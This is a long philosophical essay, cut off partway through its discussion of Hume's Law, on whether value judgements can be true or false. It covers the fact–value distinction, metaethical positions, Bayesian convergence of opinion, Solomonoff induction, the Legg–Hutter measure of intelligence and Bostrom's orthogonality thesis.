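# Facts, Values and Intelligence: Whether Value Judgements Can Be True or False

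## What the distinction says and the argument built on it

The fact–value distinction separates descriptive claims from value judgements. A descriptive claim describes how things are, were or will be without evaluating them, such as "this river floods about once in ten years". A value judgement holds that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that somebody ought to do something. The distinction belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that studies what morality is rather than which acts are moral. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have used it to argue that reason has far less authority over values than over beliefs. One version of that argument concerns intelligence. An intelligent observer turns observations into accurate statements about the world, and greater intelligence makes those statements more accurate. On this view, values are only evaluations of what the observer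 has found. Better reasoning cannot correct them because there is no objective truth about values, meaning truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

Suppose two engineers are assessing a proposed dam. They work from the same surveys and agree on every forecast, including how much power the dam will produce, how many floods it will prevent, how many families will have to leave the valley, and the extinction of a fish species found only in this river. She says the government should build the dam, and he says it should not. If they disagreed about the floods, they could check the river gauges, rerun the model or, at worst, wait some years to see. But since they agree on every forecast, they have nothing left to measure.

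People who disagree about a real dam usually also disagree about facts, such as the silt or whether the promised compensation will arrive, and much of what sounds like a clash of values disappears once somebody checks. The example assumes that the engineers agree on all the facts, in order to isolate any disagreement that remains. Some claims about what we should do can also be settled by evidence. If both engineers want to prevent floods and one of them thinks embankments would do it more cheaply, then "we should build embankments" is a claim about means, and evidence bears on it directly. Bertrand Russell (1961) made the same distinction in *Science and Ethics*, a chapter first published in 1935. Jeremy Bentham took pleasure to be the ultimate good, worked out which criminal code would produce the most of it, and concluded that the code should be much milder than the one in force. Russell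 counted all of this as science except the premise that pleasure is the good. The engineers disagree about a premise of that kind, namely how much a species of fish is worth against electricity for a city, when both of them know exactly what each choice will bring.

### The argument in four steps

1. Inference from observations yields descriptive claims, and further evidence can correct them.
2. No value judgement follows from descriptive claims.
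3. A value judgement is either a preference or some other attitude, which is neither true nor false, or else a moral belief with no fact to match it.
4. So more intelligence does not correct values.

The conclusion needs the unlisted premise that intelligence is only skill at inference and planning. Someone who defines "intelligence" to include good judgement about ends can reject step 4 without disputing the earlier steps, though the disagreement is then partly about what the word means.

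Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Even if no "ought" can be validly inferred from an "is", there may still be something for an "ought" to be true of. No claim about tomorrow's weather follows logically from the record of past weather, yet either it will rain tomorrow or it won't. A moral realist, who holds that some moral judgements are objectively true, can accept step 2 in full and conclude only that moral truths are a further sort of truth. Step 3, however, would largely establish step 2. If value judgements are attitudes without truth or falsity, they cannot follow from descriptions in the ordinary sense of "follow", in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If they are moral beliefs and all of them are false, they cannot follow from true descriptions, because truths do not entail falsehoods. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether step 3 can be established independently.

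Step 2 does little to support the conclusion without step 3. The gauge records make the engineers' flood forecast probable but do not entail it. If evidence can correct a forecast it does not entail, a lack of entailment does not show that evidence cannot correct value judgements. The argument needs the stronger claim that descriptions give value judgements no support at all, which is harder to defend. Step 1 does not depend on the other steps, but the argument uses it as a contrast. Philosophers such as Hilary Putnam, who deny that anyone can keep values out of inference, dispute that contrast.

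In step 4, "correct" means correct against a fact. Nobody denies that thinking changes what people value, and the step leaves open whether clever people tend to end up with different values from everyone else. Russell accepted something close to all four steps, yet at the end of the same chapter he recommended that people cultivate "large and generous desires" through intelligence, happiness and freedom from fear. This was consistent, because a cause can replace one desire with another without showing that the old desire was a mistake, just as a meal removes hunger without showing that the hunger was a mistake.

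### What someone values and what is valuable

The engineer who opposes the dam cares about the fish, and that is a fact about him. A psychologist could establish it, and he could be wrong about it himself if his real objection is to losing his fishing weekends. Whether the fish is worth caring about is a different question. Everything in step 1 applies to facts about what people value, so the argument cannot conclude that intelligence discovers nothing about values. A good enough observer could describe both engineers' values better than the engineers could, and still have no view about the dam.

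Russell made the point with pairs of sentences. A single Chinese Christian refutes "all Chinese are Buddhists", but only evidence about the speaker's mind can count against "I believe that all Chinese are Buddhists". Russell then offered two readings of "Beauty is good". On the first, the speaker states that he wishes everybody loved the beautiful, which is true or false but belongs to psychology or biography. On the second, which Russell thought was the properly ethical reading, the speaker exclaims "Would that everybody loved the beautiful". This asserts nothing, so there can be no evidence for or against it.

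Confusing the two questions produces bad arguments on both sides. Some people conclude that something is valuable because a poll shows that nearly everyone values it, without noticing that they still need an answer to step 2. Others argue that because values are states of people's heads, nothing outside anyone's head could make them right or wrong. This doesn't follow, because beliefs about planets are also states of people's heads, and what the planets are like makes those beliefs true or false.

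"Values" can also mean either preferences or moral beliefs. The engineer who opposes the dam might simply prefer a valley with a river in it, as he might prefer one wine to another, without thinking that people who prefer the reservoir are mistaken. Or he might believe that wiping out the fish would be wrong even if everyone, including him, stopped minding. If the two engineers have preferences, these conflict only because the government cannot satisfy both, and neither engineer has made an error. If they have moral beliefs, the beliefs contradict each other and at least one is false. Russell thought all differences about values were like one man liking oysters and another disliking them, though he admitted that people do not naturally think so about matters that seem more exalted.

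Step 3 has to cover both cases, and each needs its own argument. It is easy to show that a preference is neither true nor false, but hard to show that the engineers' judgements *are* preferences, because they have the grammar of beliefs and the engineers argue over them as if one of the two must be mistaken. Moral beliefs are plainly the kind of thing that could be true, so the defender of the argument has to show that nothing in the world makes them true.

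### Four positions

Philosophers call something truth-apt if it can be true or false. The main positions in metaethics differ first on whether value judgements are truth-apt, and then on what, if anything, makes them true.

| Position | Can value judgements be true? | Is any of them true? | Does their truth depend on attitudes? | Could better reasoning correct them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-cognitivism**: value judgements express attitudes such as approval | Not in the way descriptions can | Not in that sense | The question does not arise | Not against a fact, though reasoning can expose inconsistency |
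| **Error theory**: moral judgements claim objective truth and none of them has it | Yes | No | No; they would need a truth independent of attitudes | Only by showing that they are false, with no true one to put in their place |
| **Subjectivism**: the actual or idealised attitudes of some person or group make value judgements true or false | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where someone is wrong about the attitudes that count |
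| **Moral realism**: some moral judgements are objectively true | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if reasoning can reach the moral truths |

The last three positions are all forms of cognitivism, the view that value judgements are truth-apt and express beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* defines non-cognitivism as the view that moral sentences have no substantial truth conditions and that the states of mind they express are not beliefs. An error theorist thinks all moral judgements are false but still counts as a cognitivist, as a realist does, because both reject these two claims. The version of non-cognitivism most philosophers now discuss is expressivism, which explains the meaning of moral sentences by the attitudes they express.

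New readers often confuse non-cognitivism with subjectivism because both connect value judgements with attitudes. In the encyclopedia's example, a person can express dislike of something by saying that she dislikes it or by booing. Subjectivists think moral judgements work in the first way, and non-cognitivists think they work in something like the second. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one engineer reports that he disapproves of the dam and the other reports that she approves of it. Both reports are true, so, oddly, the engineers have not contradicted each other. Versions that appeal to a whole society's attitudes, or to the attitudes people would have after full reflection, avoid this result.

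Subjectivism also opens a gap in the four-step argument. Suppose the truth of a value judgement depends on what the speaker would approve of if she were fully informed and had thought the matter through. The engineer who favours the dam might change her mind if she vividly understood what leaving the valley would be like for the families, which appears in her forecasts only as a number. In that case her present judgement is false and reflection could correct it, even though there is no *objective* truth for it to match. So "reasoning cannot correct values" does not follow from "values have no objective truth to match" alone. The argument has to exclude this kind of subjectivism as well as realism.

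Non-cognitivism also leaves a role for reasoning. R. M. Hare, a British philosopher, held that moral judgements are prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions, but that they are universal, so anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to calling every relevantly similar act wrong. If the engineer opposes this dam because it will drive families from their homes, he cannot consistently approve a similar dam in a country he cares less about. Most non-cognitivists now extend their account from moral judgements to all evaluative judgements, including judgements about what is rational. This is awkward for the four-step argument, because "this is the rational forecast to make" then also expresses an attitude, and the contrast with step 1 becomes less clear.

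### From Hume to intelligent machines

The argument is usually traced to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that reason alone moves nobody to act. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he complained that moralists slide from "is" to "ought" without explanation. He also gave an early form of step 3, arguing that a complete list of the facts about a wilful murder would not include its wrongness. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics*, he asks the reader to examine such a murder in every light, and finds only "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts".

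The German sociologist Max Weber turned the distinction into a rule for scholars. In *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture, he told students that stating facts and answering questions of value are "quite heterogeneous problems". Medicine, for example, presupposes that doctors should preserve life and reduce suffering, but whether or when life is worth living is not a medical question. A teacher can show people which means an end requires, which side effects they must accept with it, and which ultimate positions are consistent with a given practical stand, but cannot choose among ultimate positions. Weber's example contrasted the Sermon on the Mount, which commands people not to resist evil, with an ethic of dignity, under which anyone who fails to resist evil shares responsibility for it. He held that science can refute neither and that each person has to decide.

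Weber placed ultimate values beyond the reach of science and described them as gods in endless conflict. It does not follow that judgements about them lack truth, and in this respect his position is weaker than the four-step argument. He also noticed that all scientific work presupposes that its results are worth knowing, which scientists cannot prove by scientific means. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants science wholly free of values.

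Defenders of religion had argued that values lie outside science, hoping to keep them as truths of another kind. Russell agreed that values lie outside science, but he deliberately took the further step of placing them outside *knowledge* altogether. His chief reason was that nobody can even imagine a way to settle a dispute about what is good in itself. Bentham counted everyone's pleasure equally, while Nietzsche thought that only the great man mattered for his own sake, and no evidence could change either man's mind. Russell considered the reply that people might perceive values as they perceive colours. He answered that we can prove to a colour-blind man that he lacks an ability to distinguish colours that most people have, but there is no comparable test for someone allegedly blind to value.

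This is a good reason to doubt that anyone *knows* what is valuable in itself. It is a reason to think there is no truth about it only if a question that nobody can see how to decide has no true answer, and a realist will not accept that assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, the view that there is no such truth dominated Russell's thinking from 1913 until his death, yet he admitted that he could not believe his own dislike was all that was wrong with wanton cruelty, even though he saw no way to refute the arguments for that conclusion.

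The logical positivists, a movement centred on the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s, supplied the missing assumption with a theory of meaning, which held that a sentence states nothing if no observation could verify it. Moral sentences looked like a counterexample because they seemed meaningful but could not be verified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the early non-cognitivists were more interested in answering this counterexample than in developing a moral philosophy. Rudolf Carnap treated "Killing is evil" as equivalent to "Do not kill", and inferred that there is no moral knowledge or moral error. A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson developed the related view that moral words express and arouse emotion. Someone who rejects the verification theory cannot use it to support step 3, but there are other arguments for that step.

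In recent decades, philosophers have applied the argument to machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he meant roughly instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely capable artificial mind might therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as analogous to Hume's claim about reason and morality, but narrower, because it concerns intelligence and goals and avoids the more loaded vocabulary.

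The orthogonality thesis and step 4 are different claims, though they are similar enough that people treat them as one. Bostrom notes that Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis but that the thesis does not require it. Even if objective moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly yet lack the ability to grasp them. A moral realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and still hold that the sand-counting machine has bad values, a claim that step 3 rules out.

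### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, most recently surveyed professional philosophers in 2020. Its *Survey Results* show that 62 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question on moral realism accepted or leaned towards it, while 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. Of the 1,636 who answered the question on moral judgement, 69 per cent favoured cognitivism and 21 per cent non-cognitivism.

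A more detailed question went to fewer people, with 1,024 answering, and respondents could endorse more than one option.

| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism (moral facts are a kind of natural fact) | 32% |
| Non-naturalism (moral facts are not natural facts) | 27% |
| Constructivism (moral truths come from what people would accept under suitable conditions) | 21% |
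| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |

Of the views on this list, expressivism and error theory fit step 3 most directly, and together they drew at most 16 per cent. So the four-step argument, which many people outside philosophy take for common sense, rests on a premise that most of the philosophers surveyed reject.

The number of philosophers who hold a view is weak evidence of whether it is true, and this survey has limits even as a count of their opinions. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed it, and the sample leans heavily towards English-language analytic philosophy. The cognitivism figure may also depend on question order. Excluding "other" answers, 80 per cent chose cognitivism when that question came before an apparently unrelated one, about whether concepts are innate or learned from experience, and 61 per cent chose it when it came after. Nobody has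 established whether the order caused that gap or it arose by chance.

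## How observations become accurate beliefs

Step 1 of the argument says that evidence corrects descriptive claims, and the most exact account of how it does so is Bayesian. Bayesians describe an agent's beliefs as credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Her credences before she learns a piece of evidence are her prior. When she learns evidence E, she conditionalises, which means that her new credence in any claim is her prior credence in it given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes this as setting her credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then scaling up her credences in the others by a common factor until they sum to 1 again.

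### Three alarms

Suppose the government has built the dam, and the two engineers now disagree about a fact, namely whether the wall has a leak. Her credence in a leak is 0.1 and his is 0.5. On any given day, a sensor in the wall sounds with probability 0.8 if there is a leak and 0.2 if there is not. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives the credence each should have after an alarm:

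> P(leak | alarm) = P(alarm | leak) × P(leak) ÷ P(alarm)

An alarm can happen with or without a leak, so P(alarm) is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. For her, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the denominator is 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so her credence rises from 0.1 to about 0.31. The same calculation raises his credence from 0.5 to 0.80.

The calculation is easier in odds. An alarm is four times as likely with a leak as without one, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a leak by four for every listener. Three alarms multiply the odds by 64 if they are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a leak, one alarm does not make another more likely.

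| Alarms heard | Her credence in a leak | His credence in a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The two engineers started far apart and now both think the wall is probably leaking, because they heard the same alarms and not because either persuaded the other. This kind of agreement is the main reason people call inference from evidence objective. The first alarm briefly widened the gap between their probabilities, from 0.40 to 0.49, and his odds are still nine times hers. But both odds are now very high, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

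The example also relies on the engineers agreeing about how the sensor behaves and treating the alarms as independent. They tested neither assumption. If a corroded terminal makes the sensor sound every day after the first alarm, the second and third alarms add no evidence.

### When shared evidence produces agreement

Two people who disagree about what the evidence indicates can conditionalise correctly on the same fact and move in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* describes two polling experts forecasting an election in which each of two parties has two candidates. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Then they learn who won the primaries. The first expert had thought the first party's nominee was the weaker of its two candidates, while the second had thought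 the same person was the strongest in the race. Their credences that the first party will win therefore move to 1/3 and 2/3, although neither expert made a mistake or began with an extreme opinion.

More evidence might still bring them together, and David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that under certain conditions it will. Their theorem concerns two agents who conditionalise on the same endless stream of evidence, which eventually settles every question they have opinions about. If the first agent gives zero probability to everything to which the second gives zero, then the first must be certain, in the sense of assigning probability 1, that the largest difference between their credences about any event will shrink towards zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents must be certain of this. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in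 "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the two-way condition as agreement on what events are possible. If the engineer had begun with a credence of exactly 0 in a leak, multiplying by 64 would still have given 0.

Many Bayesians have relied heavily on this theorem, because their theory otherwise allows almost any starting beliefs. Nielsen and Stewart quote the Bayesians Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who in 1963 called such merging "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". How much the theorem supports depends on how often its conditions hold. Avoiding zeros seems easy when the question is whether a wall leaks. But when there is a continuum of possibilities, as with the exact long-run frequency of floods, every prior has to give zero to some events, so the agents' choices of which events get zero must be compatible. Nielsen and Stewart argue that this assumes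 a great deal of agreement before inquiry begins, and that rationality does not require it. They prove that, under a somewhat weaker assumption, an agent must be certain only that she and the other agent will either reach consensus or polarise.

The requirement that the evidence eventually settles everything is just as demanding. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss what economists call identification problems, which do not shrink as the sample grows. Suppose officials ask the valley's families whether the promised compensation has arrived, 70 per cent reply, and 60 per cent of those say yes. The true share of all families who have received it could be anything from 42 per cent, if everyone who didn't reply is still waiting, to 72 per cent, if they have all received it. Sending out ten times as many questionnaires would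 not narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. Analysts usually arrive at a single figure by assuming that the families who didn't reply resemble those who did, but nothing in the replies supports that assumption.

Even when opinions do merge, they can merge slowly. In QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions*, two observers watch a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One initially expects heads 11 per cent of the time and the other 89 per cent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. But the probabilities they give to the long-run rate of heads being above a certain value, close to the rate they have seen, still differ by 23 points.

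Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, since two people can converge on the same error. A companion theorem addresses this by showing that a Bayesian who expects complete evidence must assign probability 1 to her own credences converging on the truth. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that this proves only that Bayesians are certain of success, not that they succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, another philosopher, Gordon Belot, thinks the theorems make matters worse by obliging people to be arrogant about their own powers of inquiry.

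### Scoring a credence

An outsider can check the engineers' confidence against whether the wall leaks. Bayesians give a claim the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and count a credence as more accurate the closer it is to that value. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the square of the distance between the two. Somebody with a credence of 0.31 that the wall leaks gets a penalty of 0.69², or about 0.48, if it does leak, and 0.31², or about 0.10, if it does not.

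The squaring matters. Suppose an engineer's real credence is *p* and she announces *q*. The penalty she should expect is

> p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what she announces, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. She therefore expects the smallest penalty when she reports exactly what she believes. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. It is easy to design a rule that isn't proper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, an engineer with a credence of 0.31 would expect a penalty of 0.43 for announcing 0.31 and 0.31 for announcing 0, so she would have an incentive to declare the wall sound.

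The Brier score also gives a reason for credences to obey the probability rules. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 that there is a leak and 0.30 that there isn't, which add up to more than 1. Her total penalty is 0.1525 if there is a leak and 1.0525 if there isn't. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, would reduce those penalties to 0.15125 and 1.05125. They are more accurate whether or not there is a leak, and she could have worked that out without looking at the wall.

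The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it penalizes a confident mistake far more severely than Brier's rule does, and the two can rank the same pair of forecasters differently. Choosing between them means deciding how bad different errors are, so this is one place where values may enter inference. Every proper rule needs an outcome to score against. The engineers can get theirs by draining the reservoir and looking, but nobody knows what to inspect to score "the government should have built the dam" as a 1 or a 0.

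### What the observations leave open

Bayes' rule lets us compute later credences from earlier ones but, as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes, the axioms of probability do not determine which prior credences to start with. After seeing a hundred black ravens, most people expect the next one to be black, but on some coherent priors the hundred ravens make that no more likely, or even less likely. Subjective Bayesians accept this and hold that every coherent prior is permissible.

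Objective Bayesians want a further rule, usually that we should spread our credence evenly over the possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. But there is more than one way to list the possibilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we know only that a square's sides are between 1 and 4 centimetres long. Spreading credence evenly over lengths gives a probability of 1/3 that the side is under 2 centimetres. That is the same as the area being under 4 square centimetres, but spreading credence evenly over areas, which run from 1 to 16, gives 3/15. Objective Bayesians have replies, including a method based on changes of unit that gives 1/2, but our ignorance alone doesn't determine which quantity we should spread our credence evenly over.

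Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher, showed that the choice of description affects even the simplest generalisation. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation leads us to expect that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green, and the second that they will be blue.

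Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which language we start with, so the date in "grue" doesn't show that the word is contrived. Suppose a language starts with "grue" and with "bleen", which swaps the two colours. In that language, "green" has to be defined as applying to things that are examined before *t* and grue, or not so examined and bleen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that the two languages are symmetrical in all their syntactic and semantic properties, so no test of that kind can pick out the predicates fit for induction. Goodman's own answer was that we should project "green" because people have projected it far more often in the past. This describes what we do quite well, but it doesn't guarantee that emeralds first examined after *t* will be green.

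Observations made before *t* are consistent with both predictions. Examining an emerald for the first time after *t* would settle this dispute, so grue does not show that there is no fact about the colour of emeralds. But the same problem can always be raised with a later *t*.

### Simplicity

Most people would say that the green hypothesis is simpler. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, and Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that intelligence tests rely on it. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth.

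After Goodman, however, an appeal to simplicity needs a measure that does not just reflect the speaker's vocabulary. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed the best-known candidate in 1964. Choose a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and call it the reference machine. The complexity K of a hypothesis is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine compute it. Solomonoff's prior gives each hypothesis a weight of

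> 2^(−K)

so every extra bit of program halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it, while almost all irregular strings of that length have no description much shorter than themselves. The prior keeps every computable hypothesis in play and leaves conditionalising to weed out those that do not fit. Its main practical drawback is that no program can calculate K in general, so anyone who wants to use it has to approximate.

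K depends on the reference machine, but switching machines adds at most a constant that is the same for every hypothesis. If *q* is a program that makes a second machine imitate the first, then anything the first machine can compute from a program, the second can compute from that program with *q* in front, so the switch adds at most the length of *q*. A similar limit applies to prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when a Solomonoff predictor faces a binary sequence generated by some program, its total number of errors is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine changes that bound only by a constant.

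A constant can still be large, since a difference of twenty bits changes prior weight by a factor of about a million. On a machine with "grue" among its basic instructions, the grue hypothesis could start with an advantage of that size, and no observation before *t* would reduce it. The theorem limits the total number of mistakes such a predictor will make, but we can't use it to decide which prediction to trust today. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that this kind of invariance falls far short of ensuring that two machines make the same predictions.

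Defenders reply that the problem fades with data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that for a short sequence somebody can always pick a machine that predicts any continuation they like. But it argues that the choice of machine stops mattering as the sequence grows, and that we can lengthen the sequence at once by putting our existing scientific knowledge in front. This is a fair reply about practice, since scientists rarely start from nothing, but it helps less with foundations if that knowledge includes theories that people accepted partly because they were simple. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the approximations a real computer could run do not always converge as data accumulate, even though the Solomonoff priors themselves do, so the choice of machine may still matter for those approximations.

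Simplicity also may not be what makes Solomonoff's method good. *Solomonoff induction* argues that the method's real virtue is that it predicts reliably across a very wide range of possible data sources, and it is hard to see what Occam's razor adds to that. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) tries to justify the razor differently. It takes convergence to the truth as a basic norm for credences and asks which priors satisfy it. If that works, we can favour simple hypotheses without assuming that the world is simple. Critics usually object that such norms concern the long run and permit almost anything in the meantime. Defenders answer that convergence is a minimum requirement, to which we can add others.

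### A measure of intelligence, and what it takes as given

Legg and Hutter used Solomonoff's weights to define intelligence itself. They began with an informal definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of different actions.
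- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probabilities of what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more.
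- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The environment supplies both observations and rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. A game that rewarded only wrong guesses would be an equally legitimate environment, and a capable agent would learn to guess wrongly. The formula measures how well an agent obtains whatever earns reward, not whether that thing is worth obtaining. This expresses mathematically the unlisted premise of the four-step argument, that intelligence is skill at inference and planning. The definition fits easily with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but it cannot be evidence that intelligence fails to improve values, because it excludes that question from the start.

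Leike and Hutter found that the measure is also much less universal than it looks. Hutter had earlier described an ideal agent called AIXI, which uses Solomonoff-style weights, always takes the action with the highest expected reward, and by construction gets the top score. Leike and Hutter built a reference machine whose prior gives great weight to one environment, which behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior follows the policy as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so, and so never learns that departing would have been harmless.

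The policy can be any that a computer could follow, including doing nothing. For a suitable choice of machine, an agent that does nothing scores as close as we like to the maximum, and an AIXI built on one machine can score as close as we like to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". The invariance theorem does not remove this subjectivity, because a predictor sees the next number in the sequence whatever it predicted, and so finds out about its mistakes, while an agent sees only the results of what it does. A bad prior can keep the agent from ever taking the action that would correct the prior.

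Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but they report that nobody has managed to define a natural one, and that comparing candidates with a reference machine still leaves us to choose the reference machine. Making the agent explore more helps. One such agent eventually does well on average whichever machine is used, though it gets there by trying actions that it has good reason to think harmful or dangerous.

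The economists Dominitz and Manski object to the basis for the weights. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one, and they point out that science finds simplicity and complexity side by side, as when simple particles combine into galaxies or binary chips into the internet. They also complain that "simplicity" is vague and that people interpret it very differently, but this is a weaker objection to Legg and Hutter than to most users of the razor, since K is exact once somebody has chosen a machine. Dominitz and Manski also fault the economist Milton Friedman for advising scientists to settle on a single hypothesis without explaining why they should. Legg and Hutter avoid this fault because the Solomonoff prior keeps every hypothesis. The first objection still stands, because a bias towards simplicity may be a good policy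 for learning without being evidence that the world is simple.

### In what sense inference is objective

Inference about the dam is objective in the sense that matters most to the four-step argument, because whether the wall leaks does not depend on anyone's attitude, and a credence about it can be more or less accurate. The difficulties with priors, grue and reference machines do not change this. If the next emerald is green, the person who expected a blue one was wrong, no matter how natural "grue" was in her language.

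Inference is objective as a procedure too. Anyone who begins with a credence of 0.1 and accepts the sensor's error rates must reach 0.31, and a third party can check the calculation. But this does not distinguish facts from values, because anyone who accepted Bentham's premise that pleasure is the good could check his criminal code in much the same way.

Shared evidence will often bring people into agreement under the conditions that Blackwell and Dubins set out. This is a weaker claim than the common belief that reasonable people with the same evidence must end up agreeing, and it allows for disagreements that last longer than a lifetime.

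Inference depends on its starting points. If "objective" meant that observations alone determine the conclusion, hardly any belief about the unobserved would be objective, and the contrast with values would disappear. A defender of the argument can still say that three alarms brought two very different priors close together, while no alarm would change what either engineer thinks a species of fish is worth. That may well be true, but it repeats Russell's point, and it counts more directly against knowledge of values than against there being truths about them.

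## Whether a value judgement can follow from facts

Step 2 of the argument says that no value judgement follows from descriptive claims. Its defenders usually cite one paragraph of Hume's *Treatise* (3.1.1). Hume complains that in every moral system he has read, the writer begins by proving that God exists, or by making observations about human affairs, and then suddenly switches from "is" to "ought". Readers hardly notice the change, but Hume thinks it matters a great deal. He argues that because "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", the writer has to explain how it can be deduced from claims that are entirely different.

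Philosophers take from this paragraph the thesis now called Hume's Law, that no set of purely descriptive premises entails an "ought". Suppose the engineer who opposes the dam argues that it will force families out of the valley, so the government ought not to build it. To make this argument valid, he has to add a premise like "the government ought not to force families from their homes", which itself contains an "ought".

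Hume's reason seems to have been about deduction in general. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden reads him as relying on an old idea about logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything that wasn't in the premises. Hume argued in a similar way about induction, since claims about what will happen also go beyond claims about what has happened. On this reading, Hume's paragraph has nothing to do with whether moral claims are true. Ralph Cudworth made the same point before Hume, and Thomas Reid readily accepted it, though both thought that moral claims were true.

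### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a book of 1949. In 1960 he changed his mind and published a set of counterexamples. The best known, slightly simplified, uses two arguments:

- **Argument A.** Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- **Argument B.** Tea-drinking is not common in England. But tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore every New Zealander ought to be shot.

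Both arguments are valid. In A, adding an alternative to a true sentence with "or" cannot make it false. In B, one of the two alternatives has to be true, and the first premise rules out one of them.

The simple version of Hume's Law fails whether or not the "or" sentence is a value judgement. If it is, argument A derives a value judgement from a plain description of English habits. If it isn't, argument B derives one from two descriptions.

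Putting the "or" sentence into a third class of mixed sentences does not solve the problem. As Humberstone points out in *A Farewell to Fragility*, the law was supposed to rule out deducing ethical conclusions from anything outside ethics, and a third class is still outside. The class would also be very large, because most working moral principles are conditionals, which are logically equivalent to "or" sentences. For example, "If the families own their land, the government ought to pay them" is equivalent to "the families do not own their land, or the government ought to pay them".

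Even so, nobody could learn what they ought to do from Prior's arguments. Humberstone notes that A and B can never both have true premises, because A has the premise that tea-drinking is common and B has the premise that it isn't. If the English do drink tea, the "or" sentence is true whatever anyone ought to do to New Zealanders. The arguments refute Hume's Law as literally stated, and the philosophers who then revised the law all tried to explain exactly why the arguments seem like a trick.

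### Words we could replace with anything

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, noticed that argument A remains valid if we replace "ought to be shot" with "is a hedgehog", or with any other expression of the same grammatical type. The same is true of an example of Prior's. Its premise is that undertakers are church officers, and its conclusion is that if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. This conclusion still follows if we replace "ought to be reverent" with "are hedgehogs" both times.

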